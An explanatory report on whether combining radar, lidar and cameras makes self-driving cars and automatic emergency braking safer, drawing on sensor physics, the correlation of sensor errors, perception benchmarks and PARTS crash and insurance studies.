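# Sensor Redundancy and Crash Risk: What Automatic Emergency Braking Studies Show About Self-Driving Cars

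## The question, the sensors and the systems

Companies that build self-driving cars disagree about which sensors a car needs. Waymo combines cameras with radar and lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. It began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project and now carries passengers without a driver in 15 US cities. Tesla removed the radar from its cars and uses only cameras, both in the cars it sells and in its robotaxi service in Texas. The disagreement raises the question of whether cars with both radar and cameras have fewer crashes than cars with cameras alone.

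Most of the road-safety data on this question comes from ordinary cars with human drivers. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when it calculates that a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted enough. Honda began selling what is generally regarded as the first commercial version in Japan in 2003, using a radar in the nose of the car, according to *Progression of Automatic Emergency Braking Technology* (2024), a test report from the American motoring association AAA. Nearly every new car, van and pickup up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States now has AEB, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. IIHS and the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), brokered the voluntary pledge by automakers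 that led to this.

The name covers a wide range of performance. To count towards the pledge, a system must slow the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A federal rule due in 2029 is much stricter. It requires systems to avoid hitting another vehicle at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. AAA points out that above 50 mph, the rule assumes the driver also brakes. In late November 2026, NHTSA announced that it was seeking to move the deadline to 2031.

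### What each sensor measures

A camera records the light that reaches it. Its images have fine detail and colour, so software can use them to read a sign, identify a red light or distinguish a cyclist from a post. A single camera does not measure distance, so software has to estimate it, for instance from the apparent size of a car, from the point where the tyres meet the road in the image, or with a neural network trained on many examples.

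A camera emits nothing, so it also depends on light and contrast. In October 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company's robotaxis in Austin stop at 11 pm mainly because they have trouble with pets in the dark, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac". Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, adds that lidar and radar do not share the problem. Glare, rain, dirt and ice also degrade camera images, and how badly depends on the hardware. Waymo (2026) describes a 17-megapixel camera that has a built-in cleaning system and retains detail in deep shadow while headlights shine straight into it. A result for one carmaker's cameras therefore may not hold for another's.

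A stereo camera is a pair of cameras mounted a known distance apart. An object's position shifts between the two images, and the shift is larger for nearer objects. The distance to the object equals the focal length times the spacing of the lenses, divided by the shift. Precision falls off quickly with range. With lenses 35 cm apart and a focal length equivalent to 1,400 pixels, a car 50 metres ahead shifts by 9.8 pixels, and an error of a quarter of a pixel puts the estimate off by about 1.3 metres. At 100 metres, the same error puts it off by about 5 metres. Stereo cameras still need light and a clear windscreen.

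Radar sends out radio waves and measures distance by timing the echo. A single measurement of the echo's change in frequency, the Doppler shift, also gives the speed at which an object is approaching. Darkness does not affect radar, and fog and rain affect it very little. But it resolves direction poorly: at 100 metres, a radar that can separate objects only when they are 4 degrees apart blurs together everything across some 7 metres, about two lanes. This is a bigger problem with stationary objects. If a car is travelling at 30 metres per second, a stopped lorry, a manhole cover and a sign gantry straight ahead all approach it at that speed, so the Doppler shift cannot distinguish the lorry from the harmless objects. Engineers of conventional systems have therefore often programmed the software to discount echoes from stationary objects, which means it sometimes discounts a real obstacle.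 Newer "imaging" radars resolve direction more finely.

Lidar fires laser pulses and times their return to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. It supplies its own light, so it can measure shape and distance directly by day or night, but it does not detect the colour of a traffic light. Rain, snow and road spray scatter the beam, and highly reflective signs can distort the point cloud, though Waymo says its latest lidar handles both problems better. Cost has also limited lidar's use. Prices have fallen as lidar has begun to appear in consumer cars, but in 2024 AAA found it only in very small numbers of premium models and thought widespread adoption unlikely before 2029. AEB statistics therefore provide some evidence about radar but almost none about lidar.

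### One emergency stop

When a car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) comes up behind another travelling at 20, its sensors first have to detect the slower car. Software then links detections from one moment to the next into a track, an estimate of where the object is and how it is moving. Tracking filters out a stray reflection that appears only once and distinguishes a car parked at the kerb from one in the lane.

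The software uses the track to calculate time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. With 30 metres between the cars and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, it is 3 seconds. If the car ahead were standing still, the closing speed would be 30 metres per second and the same gap would leave 1 second. This calculation assumes that both vehicles keep the same speed and path. Mihalascu notes in *How Does Automatic Emergency Braking Know When To Stop?* that production systems also allow for changing paths, measurement error and the chance that the driver will brake or steer.

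Radar measures both the gap to the car ahead and the closing speed. A single camera can estimate the time to collision without knowing either, because the car's image grows as the gap shrinks. If the image widens from 40 to 44 pixels in 0.3 seconds, the time remaining is 0.3 × 40 ÷ 4, or 3 seconds. This is one reason camera-only AEB is feasible. But the method depends on measuring a change of a few pixels correctly, which is harder at long range or in poor light.

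As time to collision falls, most systems warn first and brake later. AAA tested a 2024 Subaru Outback, whose AEB system uses stereo cameras and no radar, as it approached a stationary dummy car at 35 mph. The warning came at 3.16 seconds, roughly 49 metres away, and braking began at 1.93 seconds, roughly 30 metres away, so the driver had a little over a second to act in between. A 2024 Nissan Rogue, with radar and a single camera, warned and braked almost simultaneously at that speed, which left the driver no time to respond. This difference can't be attributed to the sensors, because each manufacturer also chooses how early its system intervenes.

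Speed and time to collision also determine how hard the car must brake. To stop just short of a stationary object, it needs a steady deceleration equal to its speed divided by twice the time to collision. For the Subaru that is about 4 metres per second squared, or 0.4 g, which is firm but normal braking. At 70 mph the same 1.93 seconds would require 0.8 g, close to the most that ordinary tyres can sustain on a dry road. Faster cars therefore need to detect the obstacle sooner, when it is further away and the measurements are poorer.

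The system keeps recalculating while it brakes, and releases the brakes if the obstacle moves away or, in many cars, if the driver steers or accelerates. Designers have to balance the risk of braking too late to avoid a collision against the risk of false braking, which increases if the system brakes early or on weak evidence. False braking can startle the driver and lead to a rear-end crash.

### Who is watching the road

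AEB is one of several features that use the same sensors, and the difference that matters here is who has to watch the road. Forward collision warning alerts the driver to an imminent frontal crash but leaves the braking to them. AEB also brakes, but the driver is still driving, and ideally the system does nothing for months at a time. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) works continuously, adjusting speed to keep a set gap to the vehicle ahead while the driver steers and watches. Partial automation combines ACC with continuous steering support. The car may go for miles without the driver doing much, but the driver must keep watching. Tesla describes its Autopilot as intended for a "fully attentive driver".

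In a driverless car, no human is expected to watch the road or take over if the sensors miss a pedestrian. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) treats driverless operation as different in kind from driver assistance, and calls improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone "a false summit". Waymo has an interest in that view because its competitor Tesla has built toward driverless operation from driver assistance.

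### Redundancy and complementarity

Two sensors are redundant when both can do the same job, so that one can cover for the other's failure, and complementary when they measure different things and together provide more information than either does alone. A camera that identifies the shape ahead as a car and a radar that measures its closing speed are complementary. They are also redundant if the car can still brake on radar alone when mud covers the camera. But if the software brakes only for objects that the camera has confirmed, a dirty lens disables the whole system even though the radar still works.

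Waymo describes its sensors as both redundant and complementary. Its post on the ten lessons lists redundancy separately from "complementary sensing strengths". Its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told an audience at Y Combinator's Startup School that the sensor types are "not backups to each other", because the software merges their data into one picture that is better than any single sensor could give. Yet Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) reports that in the same talk he showed a car that had caught a tree branch its wipers could not shift. The car used its other sensors to drive back to the depot, so they did serve as backups in the ordinary sense. Sensors can provide both benefits, but the two need different evidence, because complementarity should improve everyday performance, while redundancy should help mainly when something has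 gone wrong.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

There is strong evidence that AEB reduces crashes. Cars with AEB have about half as many rear-end crashes as similar cars without it, but the equipped cars carry a mixture of sensors. AAA reports that 69% of passenger-car models on the US market in 2023 paired a long-range radar with a single camera; others, like the Subaru, used only cameras. An average over all of them doesn't show how much the radar contributed.

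*Fusion AEB reduces crashes more than camera-only AEB.* Fusion AEB combines radar and camera data. Testing this claim means comparing two groups of cars that both brake automatically. A fair comparison is harder here because cars with different sensors usually differ in other ways, such as software, model year and brakes.

*A driverless car with more sensor types is safer.* Here there is no driver, the comparison usually includes lidar, and the sensors have to support every turn, merge and junction. An advantage for fusion AEB would make this claim more believable but would not prove it.

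### What the two sides argue

Dolgov argues for using several sensor types, but he accepts that cameras are "a very reasonable way to go" for a driver-assistance product or for roughly matching a human driver, since humans drive with their eyes. In a system meant to be much safer than a human, he says, weak sensing produces "a safety curve that flattens out way too early". Each further "nine" of reliability, from 99% to 99.9% and so on, takes about ten times the effort of the last, and early progress is a poor guide to where a design will stall. If Dolgov is right, AEB data may not settle whether robotaxis need lidar, because camera-only AEB could perform just as well as fusion AEB without weakening his argument.

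Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that when the company trained its models, visibility was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with one or more removed. Waymo's accompanying post gives no figures for this comparison. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt also favour Waymo, and that its experience "doesn't settle the debate".

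Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, defended the camera-only approach in early 2026 by saying that self-driving is "not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem". In a talk quoted in Tesla North's *Tesla AI Chief* (2026), he argued that a car's cameras already capture enough information and that the remaining task is to extract it. Supporters of this approach cite human drivers as proof that it can work. John Krafcik, a former Waymo chief executive, disputes the analogy, arguing that human vision is far more capable than a car's (Electrek, 2026). Cameras also cost less than lidar, and Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* points out that a cheaper car would let Tesla expand much faster if the camera-only approach succeeds. Dolgov replies that lidar prices are falling too quickly to base a strategy on today's prices.

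*Kamera gegen Sensorfusion* (Weißenberg, 2026), an article in a German engineering newspaper, gives some support to Elluswamy's emphasis on interpretation. It finds that vehicles from both camps do not reliably recognise unusual situations. Extra sensors have evidently not solved this problem, but it does not follow that cameras capture enough.

Musk goes further and argues that extra sensors do harm. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" Musk asked in an August 2025 post (reproduced in Electrek, 2025), adding that Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety. As evidence, Musk claimed that Waymo's cars could not drive on highways. Futurism pointed out at the time that Waymo had been testing on highways since 2024 with an employee at the wheel, and its driverless service has since expanded onto freeways. Musk's example was wrong, but disagreement between sensors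 is a real engineering problem. When a radar reports an obstacle and the camera image appears to show an empty road, the software can make a mistake either way, by braking for an overhead bridge or by driving into a stopped lorry.

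## What theory predicts when a second sensor is added

Engineers answer Musk's question about which sensor wins by choosing a rule for combining the two. Under an "either" rule, the car brakes if at least one sensor detects a hazard, and under a "both" rule, it brakes only if both do. Alternatively, the car can merge the data from both sensors and make a single decision from the result. Real systems mix these approaches, but the simple versions are easier to analyse.

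### The trade between missed hazards and false braking

Suppose a camera misses a fraction p1 of real hazards and a radar misses a fraction p2. The camera also raises false alarms in a fraction q1 of the car's encounters with harmless objects, such as bridges and parked cars, and the radar does so in a fraction q2. Assume for now that the errors are independent, so that an error by one sensor doesn't change the chance of an error by the other.

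Under the either rule, the car misses a hazard only if both sensors miss it, which has probability p1·p2. It brakes falsely if at least one sensor raises a false alarm, which has probability q1 + q2 − q1·q2. The product is subtracted because adding q1 and q2 counts double false alarms twice. Under the both rule, a single miss prevents braking, so the car misses a hazard with probability p1 + p2 − p1·p2. It brakes falsely only if both sensors raise false alarms at once, which has probability q1·q2.

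If each sensor misses 1 hazard in 100 and raises a false alarm in 1 harmless encounter in 1,000, the results are:

| Rule | Missed hazards | False braking |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Brake if either detects a hazard | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 500 |
| Brake only if both do | about 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The either rule cuts missed hazards a hundredfold but doubles false braking, while the both rule cuts false braking a thousandfold but doubles missed hazards. False braking matters a lot in this choice because harmless objects are so common. If a car passes 10,000 of them for every real hazard, it brakes falsely once per 100 hazards under the both rule. Under the either rule, it brakes falsely about 20 times per hazard, which few drivers would tolerate.

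This gives AEB designers a reason to require confirmation from a second sensor. But a system that brakes only for objects the camera has confirmed follows the both rule, and its radar mainly prevents false braking. Adding radar this way would not by itself reduce crashes.

A second sensor can reduce both misses and false braking if the designers also make each sensor more sensitive. Suppose they lower the detection thresholds until each sensor misses only 1 hazard in 1,000 but gives a false alarm in 1 harmless encounter in 50. Either sensor alone would then be unusable because of its false alarms. But if the car brakes only when both sensors detect a hazard, it misses about 1 hazard in 500 and brakes falsely in 1 harmless encounter in 2,500. Both rates are lower than the original single sensor's. A second sensor can therefore reduce misses, false braking or both, depending on how the manufacturer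 sets the system.

Merging the data also keeps weak evidence that a yes-or-no vote discards. Suppose that only 1 in 10,000 objects ahead is a hazard. The camera image contains a dim shape that is 50 times as likely to appear if the object is a hazard as if it is not, and the radar picks up an echo that is 400 times as likely. The odds of a hazard are 1 to 200 on the camera evidence alone and 1 to 25 on the radar evidence alone. Neither would justify emergency braking. Multiplying the starting odds by both factors gives odds of 2 to 1 in favour of a hazard.

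That multiplication also assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. Engineers have to measure a merged system's error rates because no general formula gives them. The rates depend on how the system's software, usually a neural network, weights the data from each sensor.

### When both sensors miss the same hazard

To drop the assumption of independence, let X1 equal 1 when the camera misses a hazard and 0 when it does not, and define X2 in the same way for the radar. The probability that both miss is the average value of X1·X2, which equals p1·p2 plus the covariance of X1 and X2. The covariance is the correlation, ρ, multiplied by the two standard deviations, and a yes-or-no variable with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Under the either rule, the probability of missing a hazard is therefore:

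p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

With p1 = p2 = 0.01, two independent sensors both miss 1 hazard in 10,000. A correlation of only 0.1 between their misses adds 0.1 × 0.0099, which raises the total to 0.00109, or about 1 in 917, roughly 11 times the independent rate. When the camera has missed a hazard, the radar also misses it 10.9% of the time instead of 1%. The second sensor is still well worth having because it cuts misses about ninefold, but the independent calculation predicts a hundredfold cut.

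The gap between independent and correlated pairs widens as the sensors improve. If each sensor missed only 1 hazard in 10,000, an independent pair would miss 1 in 100 million. A pair with a correlation of 0.1 would miss about 1 in 100,000, a thousand times as many. Sensors with opposite weaknesses can have a negative correlation, but this helps very little. If each sensor misses 1% of hazards, an independent pair already misses only 1 in 10,000, and a negative correlation can at most eliminate those misses.

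Two sensors' errors can be correlated even if the sensors share no parts. Suppose 1% of hazards occur in snow so heavy that each sensor misses a third of them, and each sensor misses 0.67% of all other hazards. Each still misses 1% overall, and in any given weather their errors are independent. Yet both miss about one hazard in 865, a correlation of about 0.11 that tests in good weather alone would not reveal.

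A common-cause failure is a single condition or fault that stops both sensors, or everything that relies on their data, from working properly. Weather is one example. A power fault can switch off a camera and a radar together, and a bug in shared software can corrupt the data from both. Two neural networks trained on recordings with no overturned lorries may both fail to recognise one.

The planner, the software that decides what the car should do, is another shared component. If shared components mishandle a fraction c of hazards, the car fails on a fraction c + (1−c)·p1·p2 of them, which is never less than c. If c is 1 in 1,000 and the sensors jointly miss 1 in 10,000 hazards, perfect sensors would reduce failures by only 9%. A later section describes real crashes in which fusion failed.

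### Experiments on independence

The classic evidence that independence cannot be assumed comes from software. Engineers had proposed making critical systems more reliable by having separate programmers write several versions of the same program and using the majority output. The expected benefit depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

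Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. The task, taken from a simple anti-missile system, was to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

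Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Programmers at the two universities made some of the same mistakes without copying each other. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with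 other programs.

The experiment covered one problem, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded that multiple versions may be less reliable than predicted by a calculation that assumes independent failures, not that they are useless. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and his former students later argued that a more disciplined development process can preserve independence. All 27 programs also received identical inputs, while a car's camera and radar measure different things, which should make their errors less alike.

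In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help...?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) later partly tested this by training pairs of neural networks to classify small images. On handwritten letters, the correlation between the two networks' errors was 0.71. Giving them different architectures or different starting weights barely changed it. Training them on separate sets of images reduced it to 0.58. Among the images the networks classified most confidently, their errors coincided almost perfectly, so comparing their answers would have revealed almost none of those errors.

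To imitate different sensors, the researchers showed each of five networks three-dimensional versions of handwritten digits from a different angle. The average correlation fell to about 0.25. Different inputs therefore helped more than different software, which supports the case for using different sensors. But in the example with 1% miss rates, a pair of sensors with a correlation of 0.25 would still miss about a quarter as often as one sensor, rather than a hundredth as often. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that their results do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ physically much more than two views of a digit.

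### Mobileye's case for separate subsystems

Independence matters most to Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies camera-based driver assistance to many carmakers and is developing self-driving systems. It uses one subsystem with only cameras and another with only radar and lidar, and each subsystem must build a complete picture of the surroundings. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* contrasts this with designs whose sensors are only complementary. The company has built development cars that drive on each subsystem alone.

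Mobileye argues that this makes safety much easier to demonstrate. The original version of its argument, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), starts from a target of one safety-critical sensing error per billion hours of driving. Testing a complete system against that target would take more than a billion hours. The paper instead proposes three subsystems that use different technologies and decide by majority vote. The car then misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it, and brakes falsely only if at least two raise a false alarm.

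With the error rates in the table above, a majority vote among three independent sensors would reduce both kinds of error, missing about 1 hazard in 3,400 and braking falsely in about 1 harmless encounter in 330,000. More generally, if each subsystem makes each kind of error with probability at most p, the vote is wrong with probability at most 6·c·p², where c measures how far the errors depart from independence. The probability that two subsystems make the same kind of error together must be at most c times the product of their separate probabilities. If c is small, each subsystem needs an error rate of only about 1 in 100,000, so the developer can test each one on about 100,000 examples instead of a billion.

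Mobileye now describes two subsystems and says that the probability of the whole system missing a critical object is the product of each subsystem's probability of missing it. This is the either rule with ρ equal to zero. The company estimates that each subsystem needs tens of thousands of hours of validation data, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that merges raw data. That is roughly what independence implies, since the square root of 100 million is 10,000. In *AV safety demands true redundancy*, however, Mobileye estimates only "millions" of hours for the merged system, which would make the saving much smaller.

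The saving depends heavily on the correlation. Suppose each subsystem misses a critical object once in 10,000 hours, and treat each hour as one trial. If the misses are independent, both subsystems miss together once in 100 million hours. With a correlation of 0.01, they miss together about once in a million hours, and with 0.1, about once in 100,000. In the 2017 formula, a correlation of 0.1 at these rates makes c about 1,000, which is far from small.

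Mobileye expects low correlation because cameras and radar have different weaknesses. Fog and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but the 2017 paper argues that they cause cameras to miss objects and lidar to detect "ghosts" in reflections from particles in the air.

Some experimental evidence supports the difference between cameras and radar. *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026) tested models in fog and light snow, which were left out of the training data. The camera model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false detections, fell to 0.04 in fog and 0.07 in light snow. The radar models stayed above 0.44 in all conditions.

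The argument about lidar is weaker. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) report in *RAF* that severe weather reduces the returns from both lidar and radar, sometimes leaving only a few points on an object. Lidar can therefore miss objects in the same snowstorm that blinds the camera. Physical differences between sensors also don't prevent failures that come from a shared planner, or from engineers who fail to anticipate the same unusual situation in both subsystems.

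Mobileye also cannot easily prove that the correlation is low enough. Gottschalk and colleagues show that it must be about as small as the subsystems' own error rates to get the full reduction in test data, and that a correlation of 0.01 limits the reduction to about a hundredfold. Demonstrating that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, because the evidence would have to come from joint failures, the rare events that the separate tests were meant to avoid having to count.

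Separate subsystems have advantages even if they are not independent. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, says that if one fails, the car can continue on the other, whereas a car that merges its raw data would have to stop. Whether such a car must stop depends on its design. The Waymo car with a branch across its sensors drove itself back to the depot. Mobileye also has a commercial reason to prefer separate subsystems, because it can sell the camera subsystem on its own for driver assistance.

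### What tests of perception software have found

Researchers have directly measured the benefit of merging sensor data by running detection software on recordings of real drives. They usually report average precision, a score from 0 to 100. The software assigns a confidence to each object it reports, and the score summarises how many real objects the software finds and how many of its reports are correct as the confidence threshold varies.

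Chu, Deng and colleagues, in *RaCFormer* (2024), a paper that appeared at a major computer-vision conference in 2025, compared a detector that merges camera and radar data with RayFormer, a camera-only detector. Both ran on nuScenes, a public set of recordings from Boston and Singapore. These are their scores, averaged over all types of object:

| Conditions | Cameras only | Cameras and radar | Gain |
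|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 44.7 | 53.2 | 8.5 |
| Rain | 49.1 | 55.7 | 6.6 |
| Day | 45.7 | 54.1 | 8.4 |
| Night | 27.3 | 31.6 | 4.3 |

The version with radar did better in all four conditions, but the gain was smallest at night, when radar might be expected to help most. This is probably partly because the night recordings are harder for other reasons. A lidar detector's score also fell, from 62.8 by day to 35.4 at night, even though lidar supplies its own light. The camera-only detector scored higher in rain than in sunshine, which suggests that the rainy scenes were easier. Comparing detectors within a row is therefore more reliable than comparing scores between rows.

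Radar helped most with moving objects, as expected of a sensor that can measure speed. In the full version of the detector, adding radar raised the score from 29.3 to 44.9 for objects moving faster than 5 metres per second. The gain was smallest for stationary objects, whose score rose from 45.5 to 50.1. Conventional radar software also struggles with stopped vehicles.

Chu and colleagues also switched off one type of sensor at a time and measured how well the software detected cars. With everything working, it scored 71.5. Without radar it scored 52.8, about the same as the camera-only detector's 52.0, so it lost little beyond the advantage of fusion. Without cameras it scored 27.2. The two sensors worked much better together than either did alone, but the radar was a poor backup for the cameras. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) argues that engineers should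 judge redundancy by the failure conditions it covers, which counting sensors does not reveal.

Other hardware and software can reverse this ranking. *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (2025) describes a single network that can run on any combination of sensors. Its tests used a more detailed type of radar and the K-Radar recordings, which include fog, sleet and heavy snow. For saloon cars, the camera alone scored 14.8, the radar alone 47.3 and the two together 52.7. The paper acknowledges that its camera network was weak, which partly explains the low camera score. The recordings are also unusually difficult for cameras. *DinoRADE* (2026), which tests another radar-and-camera detector on them, estimates that weather at least partly blocks the camera in about half of the 35,000 frames.

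Musk's claim that extra sensors can do harm also has some support, although the harmful sensor in this case was a camera. Park and colleagues added a camera to each of two existing detectors that used lidar and radar. Both detectors improved when the image was clear. But the networks had not learned to ignore a useless image, so when snow, rain or fog blocked the view completely, one detector's score fell from 38.8 to 25.4 and the other's from 59.0 to 55.6.

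The researchers then trained the software to estimate how reliable each part of the image was and to give unreliable parts less weight. With the camera blocked, the scores recovered to 38.4 and 59.0, almost the same as without a camera, and a clear image still improved both detectors. The harm had come from how the original software combined the data.

### Why detection scores are not crash rates

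A higher detection score can't be converted into a known reduction in crashes. Average precision counts detections of objects the car would never hit, and it combines results across many confidence thresholds, whereas a car on the road must use particular settings. It also usually scores each moment separately, although an AEB system tracks objects over time.

Mobileye's 2017 paper shows that the size of a sensing error can be a poor guide to its consequences. If software places a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead 5 metres from its true position, the error is just over 3% of the distance, yet it can move the vehicle from the roadside into the car's lane, or the reverse, which determines whether the car needs to brake hard. But if the software misses a slower car 100 metres ahead and detects it a tenth of a second later, the passengers will not notice. For this reason, Weast (2020) argues in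 *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* that a sensing failure has meaning only in the context of the whole system. Weast wrote the paper at Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time.

*DinoRADE* reports that some vehicles in the K-Radar recordings have no label, particularly parked and oncoming ones, so a detector loses points for correctly finding them. Scores also depend on which scenes were recorded. The detector in *DinoRADE* scored 51 for pedestrians in fog and about 1 in normal weather, because the foggy scenes were simple and included many pedestrians in the training data, while the normal-weather scenes were complex and included very few.

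A crash in an ordinary car with AEB usually requires the driver to fail as well. The crash rate depends on how often hazards arise, how often the driver does not react in time, and how often AEB then fails too. Correlation between driver and AEB failures matters as much as correlation between sensor failures. Low sun can dazzle both the driver and the camera, and radar could then prevent a crash that neither would. If the driver is looking at a phone on a clear day, the camera will probably detect the car ahead without help, and radar adds little. How much radar reduces crashes therefore depends on how often each situation occurs on real roads, which recordings made to test detectors do not measure.

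## What fleet crash and insurance data show about AEB

Police crash reports and insurance claims cover crashes in ordinary driving, with distracted drivers, bad weather and worn tyres. Researchers have used these records to compare millions of cars that have AEB with similar cars that do not. But a crash report does not show how many miles the car usually covers, so if cars with AEB appear in fewer reports, it may be because they are driven less.

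The largest studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which NHTSA and carmakers pool their data. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, holds and analyses the data. According to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, the US Department of Transportation pays for the work, and every member must agree before the partnership acts.

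### Estimating exposure from crashes

PARTS accounts for the missing mileage with quasi-induced exposure, a method that uses crashes a feature cannot affect, called control crashes, as a stand-in for how much the cars were driven. For AEB, the usual control is a crash in which another vehicle hits the car from behind. A car's own AEB monitors the road ahead, so it should not change how often these crashes happen, but a car that spends more time in traffic will have more of them.

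Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Crashes into the vehicle ahead | Hits from behind (control) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with AEB | 300 | 1,000 | 0.30 |
| Cars without AEB | 1,200 | 2,000 | 0.60 |

AEB reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by an estimated 50%. The cars with AEB had a quarter as many of these crashes as the others, but they also had half as many control crashes, which suggests that they were driven about half as much. They had 0.30 crashes into the vehicle ahead for every control crash, compared with 0.60 for the other cars, which gives an odds ratio of 0.5.

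Researchers calculate the odds ratio with logistic regression, a statistical model that can also adjust for other differences between the two groups. PARTS adjusts for factors including the driver's age and sex, alcohol, distraction, weather, light, the road, the speed limit, and the vehicle's type and model year.

### What the method assumes

The method fails if AEB changes the number of control crashes. A car that brakes suddenly may be more likely to be hit from behind. If that raised the control crashes in the example from 1,000 to 1,100, the estimated reduction would rise from 50% to about 55%, and AEB would appear more effective because it had caused more crashes.

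PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) compared crash rates per mile with estimates from quasi-induced exposure. Nine carmakers each chose one small SUV and one pickup, and supplied odometer readings for 8.6 million vehicles in total. Per mile driven, vehicles with AEB had 50% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead than vehicles without it. Quasi-induced exposure, applied to the same crashes, gave a 48% reduction.

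The cars with AEB were hit from behind 6% less often per mile, so there was no sign that sudden braking caused more of these crashes overall. These are the control crashes, and a 6% drop in them would make a true reduction of 50% look like 47%, which is close to the gap PARTS found. If anything, the method slightly understates the benefit. The 6% figure is uncertain, because a version of the analysis that treated each vehicle separately was also consistent with no drop.

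Quasi-induced exposure also assumes that the drivers in the two groups are similar. A driver who follows other cars too closely will run into them more often, but the risk of being hit from behind will not rise as much. If people who buy cars with AEB are careful and would have run into the car ahead 20% less often anyway, an odds ratio of 0.5 would be the product of 0.8 for the drivers and 0.625 for AEB. AEB itself would then have reduced these crashes by 37.5%, rather than 50%.

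The mileage study does not remove this concern, because its records contained no information about drivers. Careful drivers would lower the crash rate per mile in the same way. The agreement between the two methods shows that control crashes are a good substitute for miles, but not that the drivers were alike.

Researchers also need to know which cars have AEB. PARTS gets this from the manufacturers, who can look up each car by its identification number, but the data do not show whether the driver had switched AEB off. If AEB prevented 54% of crashes when on, and a tenth of drivers had switched it off, the measured reduction would be about 49%. That is the right figure for estimating the effect of fitting AEB to cars, but it understates how well the system works when it is on.

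Poor equipment records dilute the result much more. *A Real-World Evaluation of Autonomous Emergency Braking and Forward Collision Warning* (Budd, Newstead and Stephens, 2020) studied Australian crashes from 2013 to 2017. Its main estimates are for models in which only some versions had AEB. In the crashes most relevant to AEB, these models had a 27% lower risk of fatal and serious injury and a 19% lower risk of minor injury. If only half the cars in such a group have AEB, a system that halves crashes will appear to prevent only a quarter of them. The effect in the Australian cars that had AEB may therefore have been larger than these estimates.

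### Half as many front-to-rear crashes

The main result comes from PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (January 2025). Nine carmakers provided equipment records for 98 million vehicles of 168 models. MITRE matched these records with police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states between 2016 and 2023. This identified 7.7 million crash-involved vehicles, 2.1 million of them in types of crash relevant to the study.

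For AEB, the study counted two-vehicle crashes in which the front of one vehicle hit the back of the other, excluding cars that were reversing or parked. Cars with AEB had 49% fewer of these crashes as the striking vehicle. The 95% confidence interval, which reflects uncertainty due to chance, is 48% to 50%. The samples are so large that chance is a minor concern compared with the study's assumptions.

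The raw counts were 115,248 striking and 364,432 struck cars with AEB, against 467,649 and 618,350 without it. These give an odds ratio of 0.42, or a 58% reduction. Cars with AEB tend to be newer, and newer cars have fewer crashes whether or not they have AEB. Adjusting for this and other measured differences lowers the estimated reduction to 49%. That figure still includes the effects of any unmeasured differences, such as a cautious driving style.

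AEB also seems to have improved. The estimated reduction was 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for 2021 to 2023. But the later figure depends on an additional assumption, because by then very few new cars lacked AEB and could be used for comparison. PARTS measured how crash odds changed between model years 2015 and 2019 among cars without AEB, and assumed the trend continued.

For example, suppose the odds fell by 3% a year among cars without AEB. If the odds for 2022 cars with AEB were 0.45 times those for 2019 cars without it, the raw reduction would be 55%. Three years of the general trend would multiply the odds by 0.97³, or 0.91. Dividing 0.45 by 0.91 gives 0.49, so the method would attribute a 51% reduction to AEB. If other safety features improved faster after 2019 than before, this method would attribute some of their benefit to AEB.

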